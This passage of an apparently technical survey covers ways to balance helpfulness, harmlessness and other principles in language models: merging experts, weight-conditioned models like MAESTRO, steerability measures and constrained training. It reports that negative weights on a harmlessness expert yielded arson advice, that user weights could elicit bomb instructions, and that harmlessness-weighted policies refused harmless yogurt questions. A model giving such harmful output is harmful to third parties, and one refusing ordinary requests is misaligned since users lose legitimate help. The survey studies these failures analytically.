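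They also prove that averaging parameters has no comparable guarantee. For some rewards and networks, no merge gives the optimal policy under a KL penalty. One of their examples concerns attention, the part of a language model that relates words to each other. It multiplies two sets of parameters together, so reversing the sign of both changes nothing. But an even average of the original and the reversed version cancels both sets to zero. (A shared starting point makes this particular accident unlikely.)

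In a test with equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, mixing predictions produced 12.8% more reward than averaging parameters. It balanced harmlessness against humour less well than repeated training did. It also takes more compute to run, because every expert processes every token.

### Bone Soup

A different remedy keeps the parameter averaging and changes the experts. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, explain the problem with a model that has only two parameters, x and y, and two rewards:

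$$r_1 = -(x-1)^2 - (y-1)^2 \qquad\qquad r_2 = -(x-3)^2 - 4(y+1)^2$$

The experts are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), so an even merge is at (2, 0). The best point for equal weights is (2, −0.6), because the second reward penalises errors in y four times as heavily as the first. The even merge gets a weighted reward of −3.5, compared with −2.6 at the best point. Changing the proportions raises the merge's reward to at most −2.86, because a merge uses the same proportion for both parameters and the best point needs a different one for each.

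Xie and colleagues instead train each expert on a mixture of all the rewards, with most of the weight on one. In the example, experts trained with weights of 60/40 and 40/60 are at about (1.8, −0.45) and (2.2, −0.71). Merging them evenly gives (2, −0.58), which is almost exactly right. These experts are closer to the compromises that users are likely to want, so the merged model doesn't have to be as far from them.

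The merging proportions must account for the mix of rewards each expert was trained on. If each expert's main reward had 70% of the weight and the other reward 30%, a user who wants weights of 60/40 needs 75% of the first expert and 25% of the second, since 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6. For weights of 90/10, the same calculation gives 150% and −50%, so the method has to extrapolate beyond its experts.

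Xie and colleagues measured the area that each front dominates, so in this table and the next one higher is better.

| Trade-off | Rewarded soups | Mixing predictions | Bone Soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.24 |
| Helpfulness and humour | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.24 |
| Faithfulness and overall preference, in summaries | 0.61 | 0.62 | 1.12 |

Part of this lead may come from how Bone Soup tunes its last step, which moves the merged model further from the starting model. Lee and colleagues report that the released code tunes this step on data that overlap with the training set. They left the step out of their own comparison, and Bone Soup still did better than rewarded soups.

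Mixed rewards may also make training steadier. In *Merge and Guide*, training on factuality alone fluctuated strongly, and adding other rewards reduced the fluctuations, perhaps because the errors of several reward models partly cancel.

However, the improvement makes the experts less separate. A developer who adds a principle to rewarded soups trains one more expert, but in Bone Soup the new principle enters every expert's reward, so the developer has to retrain them all.

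### Where merging falls short

Lee and colleagues compared both soups with a single model that they had trained directly on many different weightings, which it reads from the prompt. These are average hypervolumes over five runs:

| Trade-off | Rewarded soups | Bone Soup | Direct training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | 8.79 | 9.48 | 10.59 |
| Humour and helpfulness | 5.54 | 6.98 | 8.87 |
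| Summary quality and faithfulness | 0.92 | 1.47 | 1.48 |

The merged models did clearly worse than direct training on the two assistant tasks. Bone Soup matched direct training on summaries, but Lee and colleagues found little conflict between the two rewards used for that task.

Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, tested merging on an easier task. They trained models with weights on helpfulness of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1, merged neighbouring pairs, and compared each merge with a model trained at the weight halfway between. They detected no difference in 5 of 10 comparisons. On harmlessness, the merges were much closer to the directly trained models than the nearest trained models were, with an average gap of 1.18 against 2.32. On helpfulness, the gaps were about the same (1.11 and 1.06), and the merge at a weight of 0.9 was far from the directly trained model.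 Each model was trained only once, so chance may explain some of the gaps.

Merging can also fail. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*, merged an expert that answers briefly with one that reasons at length, hoping for a model that would do either on request. The merged model behaved like whichever expert had the larger share, whatever the prompt asked for. When they merged a mathematics expert with a coding expert, accuracy on a mathematics test fell from about 85% to below 50% as the coding share rose. They attribute this to the experts drifting too far apart during training. Experts trained on 70/30 mixtures of the data merged well across a wide range of proportions. Using a search to choose the proportions also helped ordinary experts. A merge of three scored 83.1% on the mathematics test, against 84.4% for the mathematics expert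 alone.

Kim and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. Experts trained on rewards seem to merge more easily. In *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026), merging lowered instruction-following scores by 18% to 36% for imitation-trained models. For models trained with GRPO, which uses rewards, the change ranged from a 4.6% loss to a 0.4% gain. However, those experts had different skills, and skills such as mathematics and coding conflict less than principles can.

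Drift may still be a problem for experts trained on rewards. Rame and colleagues doubled the length of training and saw no harm, but *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) treats divergence between experts as a weakness of rewarded soups. Its method merges the experts repeatedly during training so that they keep returning to a common point. Kim and colleagues do something similar between rounds of training.

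### Cheaper weights and the same trade-offs

Once the experts exist, anyone who has them can easily change how much weight each one gets, including in ways their developers never intended. Shi and colleagues showed that giving a harmlessness expert a negative weight can make the output more harmful. With weights of 5 on helpfulness and −4 on harmlessness, the harmlessness score was −14.88, compared with −8.26 for the helpfulness expert alone, and the model recommended ways to burn down a house. A rewarded soup with the same weights only repeated one word.

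Both kinds of merging try to reproduce the policies that training on a weighted sum of the rewards would have produced, and researchers count any shortfall from those policies as an error. A close match therefore shows that the method works, but not that keeping the rewards separate made a new trade-off possible. Merged models sometimes beat models trained directly on the weighted sum. Rame and colleagues suspect that averaging parameters smooths out some of the noise in training, which would mean that the direct runs hadn't reached the best policies possible for their reward weights.

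Users can still choose among the merges by their own rule. Someone who distrusts weighted sums could test 11 merges and pick the one whose lowest average score is highest. But in the example with A, B and C, mixing predictions never makes B the most common answer, because no weighted sum selects it. Averaging parameters might produce B, but only by accident.

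## Models that take weights as input and whether users can steer them

Merged models let someone choose weights after training, but they require several expert models and only approximate the policies that direct training would produce. A single model can offer the same choice if it takes the weights as input along with the prompt. The best such models now cover more of the Pareto front than merged models do and require less training. It is less certain that users can steer them well, because the meaning of "70% helpful" depends on the scales of the reward models, and people tend to state such numbers without thinking about scales.

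### What counts as steerable

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls a model steerably pluralistic if it can adopt a given value or perspective on request and reflect it faithfully in its answers. The paper contrasts this with a model that presents every reasonable answer at once, and with one that gives each answer as often as some population would.

For trade-offs between objectives they define a more exact test. Let f be a rule that turns a model's average scores into one number, such as a weighted sum with 70% on helpfulness, and let M with the subscript f be the model when set to that rule. The model is steerable over a set of rules if, for any two rules f and g in the set,

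$$f(M_f) \;\ge\; f(M_g)$$

When scored with 70/30 weights, the model must do at least as well at its 70/30 setting as at any other. A model that ignored its settings would also pass, because it would score the same at all of them. Sorensen and colleagues therefore suggest a benchmark that adds up the scores f(M_f) over all the rules, so that a model also has to do well at each setting.

They acknowledge that such a test is incompatible with the view that some values cannot be traded off at all. More than a year later, *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) reported that there was still no benchmark of this kind, and adapted two datasets of annotated answers to make one.

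### Three places to put the weights

Methods for training one steerable model differ mainly in how the user's preference enters it, as Lee and colleagues explain:

- As target scores in the prompt. SteerLM (2023) and Rewards-in-Context (2024) learn by imitating answers labelled with their reward scores. The prompt then asks for particular scores, so developers need to know the range of each reward and how to turn a user's weights into targets.
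- As weights in the prompt. In MO-ODPO (2025), the model writes two answers, and training favours the one with the higher weighted sum under the weights in the prompt. The size of the gap between them makes no difference.
- As settings of adapter layers, which are small sets of extra parameters added to a model. Panacea (2024) uses the weights as scaling factors inside each adapter. Conditional Language Policy (2024) keeps several copies of some parameters and mixes them in proportions that depend on the weights.

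A target specifies the scores a model should reach, whereas weights set how much of one score is worth trading for another. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two in a method called Multi-Objective Control. It puts weights in the prompt and maximises the weighted sum of the scores, but it also penalises the model if its average scores are too far from the weights themselves. A request for (0.8, 0.2) therefore pulls the scores towards 0.8 and 0.2.

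He et al. tested this in a simulated world where a fisherman can either fish or gather wood. Ordinary training on weighted sums, with weights from 0.1 to 0.9, produced policies that mostly pursued one of the two activities, as expected mathematically when the Pareto front is nearly flat. Multi-Objective Control produced policies on the front that stayed close to the requested proportions.

However, if a policy scores 0.6 on a principle with a weight of 0.2, the penalty pushes that score down, even though the weighted sum still pushes it up. This is odd because someone who cares less about helpfulness than about harmlessness rarely wants less helpfulness for its own sake.

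Apart from the methods based on imitation, this family has roughly the same objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, w)} \Big[ \sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y) \Big]$$

For each prompt x, training draws a preference vector w from a distribution p, gives it to the policy as input, and uses it to weight the rewards for the answer y, with the usual KL penalty. If one network could represent the best policy for every preference vector, and training reached that optimum, the choice of p would hardly matter as long as it covered every region. Real networks and training budgets are limited, so the policy is better for some preference vectors than for others.

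### MAESTRO and its adversary

Lee and colleagues show how training on a fixed distribution of weights can neglect some users. Suppose 10% of the sampled weights are hard to serve, and one policy scores 0.5 higher than another on the easy 90% but 0.5 lower on the hard 10%. The first policy's average is higher by 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4, so training on the average favours it even though it does worse for the users who are hardest to serve.

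Sampling the hard weights more often would help if developers knew which ones they were, but which weights are hard depends on the principles. Lee and colleagues tried three fixed distributions. When they trained for harmlessness and helpfulness, sampling mostly balanced weights worked best. For humour and helpfulness, the same distribution worked worst and made the Pareto front collapse, while sampling mostly lopsided weights restored it.

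Their own method, MAESTRO (October 2026), changes the distribution during training. It draws the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces lists of positive numbers that sum to one. The distribution's parameters, α, control how balanced those lists are and which principle they favour. An adversary, which is just a second update rule, adjusts α against the policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\alpha}\; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \text{Dir}(\alpha)} \big[ J_w(\pi) \big]$$

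Here J is the policy's average weighted score when it receives the weights w. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Draw eight preference vectors, one for each of eight prompts, and let the policy answer. In the first round, all preference vectors are equally likely.
2. Score the answers and adjust α so that weights with low weighted scores become more likely.
3. Draw new weights for another 64 prompts and train the policy on the weighted rewards.

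In the second step, the adversary uses each answer's standing within the batch instead of its raw reward, so that rewards with large numbers don't dominate. Lee and colleagues also keep the distribution over preference vectors spread out, because if the adversary chose only the worst vector, training would jump from one vector to another as the policy improved.

A weighted score can be low even when training hasn't neglected those weights, because the best achievable score depends on the weights. With answers A (0.9, 0.1) and C (0.1, 0.9), the best score is 0.9 if all the weight is on helpfulness, but 0.5 if the weights are equal. An adversary that selects weights with low scores would keep selecting equal weights even if the policy were already perfect there. Comparing each score with the best achievable one would solve this, but finding the best one requires a separate training run for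 every preference vector, which MAESTRO is meant to avoid.

### What MAESTRO achieved

MAESTRO is the directly trained model that clearly beat both soups on the assistant tasks. Lee and colleagues took the prompts for those tasks from the HH-RLHF and BeaverTails collections. The table compares MAESTRO with two other single models on harmlessness and helpfulness, using BeaverTails prompts, most of which invite harm. The scores are averages over five runs.

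| Method | Hypervolume | Weighted score at the worst-served weights | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.02 | 20.12 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.32 | 20.37 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 0.76 | 8.95 |

Bone Soup, the strongest merged model, scored 0.41 at the weights where it did worst. MAESTRO also matched or beat the 11 policies that Lee and colleagues trained separately, one for each preference vector, in less than a tenth of the time. On summaries, however, Panacea and Bone Soup had higher average weighted scores than MAESTRO.

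The adversary accounts for only part of this. On HH-RLHF, training with mostly balanced weights covered about as wide a range of harmlessness and helpfulness as MAESTRO did, with somewhat worse trade-offs within that range. The adversary made a much bigger difference for humour and helpfulness.

Two further checks suggest that the model had learned to follow weights in general. Lee and colleagues rescored the answers with reward models not used in training, and MAESTRO stayed ahead, while Rewards-in-Context fell far behind. They also took a model trained on one pair of principles and gave it weights for the other pair. Its answers covered four to five times the range that a model without this training produced from the same prompts.

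Changing the weights changes how the trained model answers "What are some animals i can hunt for fun?" With all the weight on helpfulness, it lists deer, ducks and other game. With equal weights, it gives a similar list and adds advice about local laws and licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it declines to answer.

MAESTRO changes the sampling but keeps the weighted sum. Lee and colleagues note that their guarantee covers only supported points, so no setting makes the model prefer the balanced answer B over A and C. As with merging, this fits the postponement thesis, since the user makes the same choice of weights later and with almost no extra computation.

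*GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains policies to distribute a simulated city's resources according to weights given as input. It uses a smoothed version of the Tchebycheff rule to reach points that weighted sums miss. The designer has already chosen this rule, so the user of such a policy still sets only the weights.

### Whether behaviour follows the request

A large hypervolume doesn't show that a model follows the requested weights, because a model that confused 80/20 with 20/80 would produce the same set of points and dominate the same area. Jiang and colleagues therefore add an ordering score, which measures how consistently the results follow the requested weights. In their experiments, a network designed for graphs covered more of the front on large problems but matched the requested weights less well. Lee and colleagues' average weighted score would also reveal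 swapped weights, because it is calculated for each policy using the weights that policy received.

Results can follow the right order and still move by surprising amounts. Take the earlier policy that chooses among A, B and C with β at 0.1 and a starting model that gives all three equally often:

| Requested weight on helpfulness | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are A | 38% | 68% | 86% | 94% | 97% |

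The first ten points change the share by 30 points, and the last ten change it by about 3. This policy is optimal for its objective, so better training would not make these changes more equal.

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured both the size of the change and its side effects. They asked language models to rewrite texts, for example to make one slightly more formal and much shorter. Fixed formulas scored reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length from 0 to 1. If z₀ is the list of scores for the original text, z* the requested scores and ẑ the scores of the rewrite, the steering error is the distance between z* and ẑ. They split it into two parts:

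- Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change.
- Orthogonality is the change in other directions, divided by the size of the whole change.

Suppose a text scores 0.2 for both difficulty and formality, and a user wants to raise difficulty to 0.6 without changing formality. If the rewrite scores 0.5 on both, miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. Orthogonality is 0.3 / 0.42, or about 0.71, because formality changed as much as difficulty did.

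Chang and colleagues found something close to this. The best single-attempt result, from Llama 3.3 70B, had a median orthogonality of 0.718 over 2,048 requests, so the typical side effect was about as large as the intended change. Larger models were better calibrated but had nearly the same side effects. Llama's median error was 0.535 on requests that go against common patterns in text, such as making text harder to read but less formal, compared with 0.404 on requests that follow them. Detailed instructions did not solve the problem. Taking the best of several attempts helped but required generating them all.

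Those models had no special training to follow such requests. When Chang and colleagues trained an 8B Llama model with steering error as a penalty, its average error on two qualities fell from 0.300 to 0.119. Nearly all the improvement was in calibration, and side effects rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. Before this training, the model had kept side effects low partly by returning 13% of the texts unchanged. After training, requests that go against the usual pattern had no more side effects than other requests, but mainly because side effects on the other, easier requests had grown.

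Reading level and formality are easy to measure, which makes this a clean test, but they are very different from moral principles. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) tested 32 values, rights and duties, including duties from Ross's theory. They told ten models from 2025 or earlier to answer as a person who strongly or slightly holds, or rejects, a given value, and ranked the answers against reference texts. Answers from Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed a lot in both directions, while those from Claude 4 Sonnet and Phi-4 changed little, especially when the models were told to reject values such as benevolence. Some values barely changed in any model, and others, such as hedonism, were easy to raise but hard to lower.

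When asked for several values at once, the models combined similar ones roughly as expected, but with opposed ones they tended to follow one and neglect the other. With five values at different strengths, the one with the strongest positive request dominated, and values that the model should have rejected mostly moved towards neutral. So a user who asks for 50% of one principle, 30% of another and 20% of a third may get mostly the first. But Kim and colleagues steered these models with instructions, and training on weighted rewards might give more even results.

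*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that control weakened steadily as requests became more exact, even when they concerned only one quality at a time. It can also be hard to tell whether steering has worked. In one of the areas that *Whose Alignment?* (2026) studied, models gave the right decision about equally often, despite differing widely in how well they followed an organisation's decision process. A user who looks only at answers could therefore conclude that a model had adopted their priorities when it had reached the same answers by other means.

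### What people mean by 70%

Suppose a model follows its weights perfectly. The user still has to state the right ones, and the same number can mean different things under different reward models. Someone who asks for 70% helpfulness and 30% harmlessness gets these totals for A and C:

| Scale of the harmlessness score | Total for A | Total for C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.66 | 0.34 | A |
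| 0 to 3 | 0.72 | 0.88 | C |

On the longer scale, a 70% weight on helpfulness has the same effect as 44% did on the original one, even though neither the answers nor the user's request has changed. The user would have to ask for 87.5% to get the original balance back. MAESTRO trains its policy on raw rewards, and its humour and helpfulness scores come from different kinds of models, so equal weights on the two have no obvious meaning.

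Stretching every reward to the same range, as MO-ODPO does, can exaggerate small differences on a principle where nearly all answers score alike. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, illustrates the problem with three cars. The buyer gives price a weight of 70% and fuel economy, performance and style 10% each. The prices run only from $15,900 to $16,100, but after stretching, the cheapest car scores 10 for price and the most expensive scores 0. The cheapest car wins with 7.0 points to the next car's 4.1, although it saves at most $200 and is worst or joint worst on everything else. If the buyer cuts the weight on price to about 18% to reflect the narrow range, the most expensive car wins easily.

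In theory, people should correct for this by giving less weight to an attribute whose range is narrow, but in practice they adjust too little. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* found this in experiments with both methods it tested. Monat puts the average adjustment in those experiments at 0.34 on a scale where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means the correct amount.

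How the question is asked matters a great deal. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* compared three ways of asking, and by Monat's account the index was:

- 0.12 when people stated directly how important each attribute was,
- 0.62 when they compared the value of going from worst to best on each attribute,
- 0.63 to 0.78 when they said how much of one attribute they would give up for another.

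Typing "70% helpful" into a prompt is a direct statement of importance, the method that did worst.

One response is to ask better questions, for instance by showing users pairs of real answers and inferring weights from their choices. The other, which Monat prefers, is to change the scales. He argues that people have a fairly stable sense of what matters to them, so analysts should let them keep their weights and fix the ends of each scale at the best and worst outcomes they can imagine, regardless of the options available. In a reward model, a harmlessness score of 0 would then always represent something like serious injury, rather than the least safe answer in a harmless dataset. This approach would suit a setting that people choose once and use for many prompts, but it requires reward models that can measure harm on such a scale.

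The list of principles also influences the weights users choose. Experiments beginning with Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, suggest that people give an attribute more total weight when it is split into several smaller ones. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* explains this by assuming that people start from equal weights and then adjust too little. Under that assumption, users weighting helpfulness and harmlessness would start from 50% each. If a developer replaced harmlessness with physical safety, privacy and fairness, users would start from 25% for each of the four principles, so the three that replaced harmlessness would start with 75% in total.

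Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, warn that averages over large groups don't show that individuals have this bias, and that averaging itself pulls weights towards equality. Still, a developer who offers users three sliders for safety and one for helpfulness may have influenced the result before anyone moves one.

### Which weights users should control

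Lee and colleagues illustrate their prompt format with "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful. How can I make a bomb?" A user could also reverse the numbers. Suppose full instructions score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, while a refusal that offers something safe instead scores 0.2 and 1. At 20% helpfulness, the refusal has the higher weighted score, 0.84 to 0.20. At 60%, the instructions score higher, 0.60 to 0.52. MAESTRO trains on preference vectors from the whole range, including those that give harmlessness almost no weight, so it trains the model to give such instructions when the weights favour them.

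Limiting the weights that users may choose is not enough. In this example, the instructions would still score highest if harmlessness had to have at least 40% of the weight, and the percentage needed to exclude them varies with the request. If every answer must instead score at least 0.5 for harmlessness, the instructions are excluded at any weight, and the user's weights decide only among the remaining answers. Constrained training can build such a minimum into a policy, but here it must apply to each answer, not just to the average.

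Some principles, such as humour, length and formality, need no floor because a poor choice affects almost no one but the user. Harmlessness is different when the harm falls on other people, who have no say in the weights. Honesty falls in between. A novelist can reasonably ask for invented facts, but the same setting could produce a false product review that misleads its readers. Even the hunting question involves a third party if animals' interests count, which people disagree about. Whether a user should be free to turn down a principle therefore depends less on the principle than on who the answer affects, and that can change from one prompt to the next.

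*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) raises a related objection to treating steerability as control. It argues that adjusting a model to its user's wishes is too limited when several groups have a stake and need to negotiate over conflicting values. Even a model that follows one user's weights accurately can't replace that negotiation.

Sorensen and colleagues support letting users customise a model within guardrails, and give hate speech as an example of what developers may want to rule out. They admit that deciding which attributes are acceptable can be subjective or arbitrary, and call for more discussion of where to set the limits. Users would then choose weights within those limits, while whoever sets the limits decides the trade-offs that matter most to people other than the user.

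Another of their proposals could help decide where the borders go. It models the ratings of each member of a jury and combines them with a formula that can range from the average to the minimum, though somebody still has to choose the jury and the formula. If nine jurors rate an answer 0.9 and the tenth, whom it puts at risk, rates it 0.1, the average is 0.82 and the minimum is 0.1. A floor on the average would let the answer through, while a floor on the minimum would protect the tenth juror but also let any single juror block an answer.

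A floor also depends on the accuracy of the reward model that measures it. On HH-RLHF, Lee and colleagues found that policies with a high weight on harmlessness refused to explain the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training had rewarded such refusals, whereas a second harmlessness model penalised them. A user who can set the weights can respond to these refusals by raising the weight on helpfulness. If a developer used the first reward model to enforce a floor, it could block ordinary answers for everyone, and users would have no setting to restore them.

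## Training methods that seek Pareto improvements or enforce limits

People find it hard to say how much weight each principle should get, and some training methods are presented as not needing these weights. Some look for changes that improve the score on every principle at once. Others maximise the score on one principle and set minimum scores for the rest. Both kinds still weight the principles at every training step, and the developer settles the trade-off through other choices, such as the scale of each score, the starting point or the minimum scores.

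### The shortest mix of two gradients

For each principle, training can compute a gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises that principle's average score fastest. Let g₁ be the gradient for helpfulness and g₂ the gradient for harmlessness. Training on a weighted sum adds the two in fixed proportions, so one score can fall if the gradients conflict. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Jean-Antoine Désidéri proposed in 2009, chooses new proportions at every step. Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, adapted it to deep networks that learn several image tasks at once. The algorithm has three steps:

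1. Among all mixes g = αg₁ + (1 − α)g₂, with α from 0 to 1, find the shortest.
2. Change the parameters by a small step along g.
3. Repeat until the shortest mix is zero.

For two principles, the answer to the first step is

$$\alpha = \frac{(g_2 - g_1)\cdot g_2}{|g_1 - g_2|^2}$$

or the nearer of 0 and 1 if this falls outside the range. At the shortest mix, a small change in α no longer changes the length, so g is perpendicular to g₁ − g₂. This means that g·g₁ equals g·g₂. Because g is a mix of the two gradients, both products also equal |g|². A small step of size η therefore raises both scores by about η|g|².

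Suppose a model has only two parameters, with g₁ = (2, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1). Equal weights give the direction (0.5, 0.5), which raises helpfulness by 1 per unit of step size and leaves harmlessness unchanged. The shortest mix has α = 0.4 and gives the direction (0.2, 0.6), which raises both scores by 0.4 per unit of step size.

The 0.4 is still a weight, even though nobody chose it, and it depends on the scales of the scores. If helpfulness ran from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, g₁ would be (20, 0) and α would drop to about 0.05. Measured on the original scale, harmlessness would rise ten times as fast as helpfulness. Because MGDA gives both principles equal gains in points, whoever sets the scales also decides how much each principle improves relative to the other.

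### What stopping guarantees

A policy is Pareto-stationary if no small change to its parameters would raise every score to first order. MGDA stops at such points. It computes the shortest weighted average of the scores' gradients. If this average is zero, the weighted first-order gains in any direction add up to zero, so they can't all be positive. If it isn't zero, a small enough step along it raises every score. *Feedback Control for Multi-Objective Graph Self-Supervision* (2026) includes a proof of this for any number of objectives.

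The guarantee covers only small steps. Sener and Koltun note that every Pareto-optimal point is Pareto-stationary, but the reverse may not hold. According to *Unleashing the Power of Multi-Task Learning* (2024), MGDA can stop at a point off the Pareto front unless the objectives are convex, and those of neural networks generally aren't. For example, if a policy almost always gives answer D (0.4, 0.4), both gradients are close to zero and training can stall, even though answer B (0.45, 0.45) is better on both principles.

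Stopping on the front doesn't guarantee a sensible balance either. Suppose a policy can vary only how often it gives A (0.9, 0.1) instead of C (0.1, 0.9). Any change raises one score by exactly as much as it lowers the other, so the two gradients always cancel when weighted equally, and MGDA never takes a step. A policy that starts with 90% A therefore stays there, as does one that starts with 10%. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes more generally that MGDA can end anywhere on the Pareto set, without explicit control over where.

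### Later ways of setting weights automatically

MGDA needs a separate gradient for every principle, and each gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) introduces PAMA, which avoids computing these separate gradients. It works on each answer's advantages instead, one for each principle, and replaces negative ones with zero. The shortest mix of several numbers that are zero or higher is the smallest of them. An answer with advantages of 2 for humour and 0.5 for length therefore counts as 0.5, and one with 2 and −0.5 counts as 0. The model learns from answers that do well on every principle, but training never directly makes a bad answer less likely.

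He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA reaches a Pareto-stationary point, but the proof relies on dropping the negative advantages, which changes the objectives. In their experiments with models of up to 7 billion parameters, PAMA beat both a fixed weighted sum and a version of MGDA, but one of the two rewards was always for longer text. When Lu and colleagues rebuilt PAMA for mathematics problems, its accuracy was between 0.34 and 0.38, while training with fixed weights reached at least 0.75. They had to work from the published description, so their version may differ from the original.

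Lu and colleagues also have a method of their own that needs no stated preferences, in addition to the one that rewards extending the front. After each step it updates every weight by

$$w_i \;\leftarrow\; w_i \, e^{\,\eta I_i/\mu}, \qquad I_i = g_i \cdot \sum_k g_k$$

and rescales the weights to sum to one. Here η is a learning rate and μ limits how fast the weights move. A principle gains weight if its gradient is long or agrees with the others. In the two-parameter example, I is 2 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, so the weight on helpfulness rises above one half. MGDA lowered it to 0.4 on the same gradients, so these two automatic rules disagree about which principle needs more weight.

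With this method, Qwen3-8B averaged 83.6% accuracy and 650 tokens per answer across its non-dominated versions, compared with 83.0% and 861 tokens for equal fixed weights. The weight on conciseness fell from one third to about one fifth because the model quickly learned to be concise. The starting weights still affect later ones because each update multiplies the previous weights. On Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, shorter answers consistently meant lower accuracy, and the method helped little.

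*Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that methods which avoid every conflict stop too early, because reaching a better policy may require one score to fall along the way. Its method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus, reduces the penalty for a fall in one principle's score if the other principles' scores rise enough. The developer still sets the weights and a temperature that controls how readily training waives a penalty.

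The lenient rule reduces the losing principle's penalty according to how much the other principles gain, not how much the losing principle loses. Suppose a piece of text has an advantage of +0.4 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness. With weights of 0.5 each, the total is −0.3, so ordinary training makes the text less likely. At a temperature of 0.05, the lenient rule removes nearly all of the harmlessness penalty, so the total becomes about +0.2 and training makes the text more likely. The rule is equally lenient when harmlessness gains and helpfulness loses.

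In practice, this did not make the model more harmful than models trained with competing methods. With an 8B Llama model, a judge gave the lenient method 9.28 for harmlessness and 5.71 for helpfulness, against 8.87 and 5.18 for a method based on MGDA. But the temperature had a large effect on the balance between objectives. In an experiment with humour and helpfulness, increasing it from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the humour score from 0.97 to 1.69 and lowered the helpfulness score from 1.71 to 0.83.

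### Limits in place of weights

Constrained training maximises one principle while keeping another within a limit. *Safe RLHF* uses a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm, and requires the average cost to stay below a threshold. The same idea works with a minimum for harmlessness. If H is a policy's average helpfulness, S its average harmlessness and b the minimum, training looks for

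$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_{\pi}\; \Big[ H(\pi) + \lambda\,\big(S(\pi) - b\big) \Big]$$

The Lagrange multiplier λ acts as the weight on harmlessness. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes a method in which the developer sets the threshold in advance and training adjusts λ. The multiplier rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls when the policy is within it. *BeaverTails* (2023) reports that Alpaca-7B's costs, as scored by a fixed cost model, fell when it was trained this way.

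Suppose a developer wants the highest average helpfulness with harmlessness of at least 0.6, and ignores the KL penalty for now. Mixtures of A and C are the best policies available, so let p be the share of A:

$$H = 0.1 + 0.8p \qquad\qquad S = 0.9 - 0.8p \;\ge\; 0.6$$

The limit caps p at 0.375, so the best policy gives A 37.5% of the time and C otherwise, with an average helpfulness of 0.4. At this point a small change in p must leave the bracketed total unchanged, so 0.8 − 0.8λ = 0 and λ = 1.

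A multiplier of 1 amounts to equal weights, which give every mixture of A and C the same score and so could not have determined the 37.5% figure alone. A limit of 0.7 would have produced 25% A, again with a multiplier of 1. The limit determines the mixture, while the multiplier only measures how much helpfulness is lost by tightening the limit, which here is one point for each extra point of harmlessness.

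With the same KL penalty and starting model as before (β = 0.1), the multiplier settles at about 1.08, and the policy gives A 29% of the time, B 14% and C 56%. A multiplier of 1 would give a harmlessness of 0.49. Constrained training finds this small difference automatically, while a developer who set weights directly would have to find it by trial and error.

Because this limit applies to an average, it still allows 37.5% of the answers in the example without a KL penalty to score only 0.1 for harmlessness. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two stricter successors to Safe RLHF. HC-RLHF requires high confidence that the policy meets the safety limit, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average.

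Adjusting the policy and the multiplier together can also be unstable. In the example, when the multiplier is slightly below 1, the best policy is to always give A, which breaks the limit and pushes the multiplier up. Once the multiplier passes 1, the best policy is to always give C, and the multiplier falls again. The share of A averages 37.5% over many rounds, but the final policy, which a developer would release, gives only A or only C.

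Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, address this problem with "optimistic" updates. Each round makes a trial update of the policy and the multiplier, then uses the trial values to make the real one. They prove that the last policy converges to the best one if the policy can be any probability distribution. For an actual network, the last policy comes close to the best one, and the remaining gap depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent. The proof assumes that some policy meets every limit by some margin. No mixture of the four answers meets limits of 0.6 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, so the proof would not apply to those limits.

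If several principles have no limits, they still need weights. In this framework, the user supplies a preference vector for the principles to maximise, and the developer sets a threshold for each of the others. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) maximises a single principle and keeps all the others above adjustable thresholds, so someone has to decide which principle to maximise without a threshold.

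### Nine algorithms and one falling score

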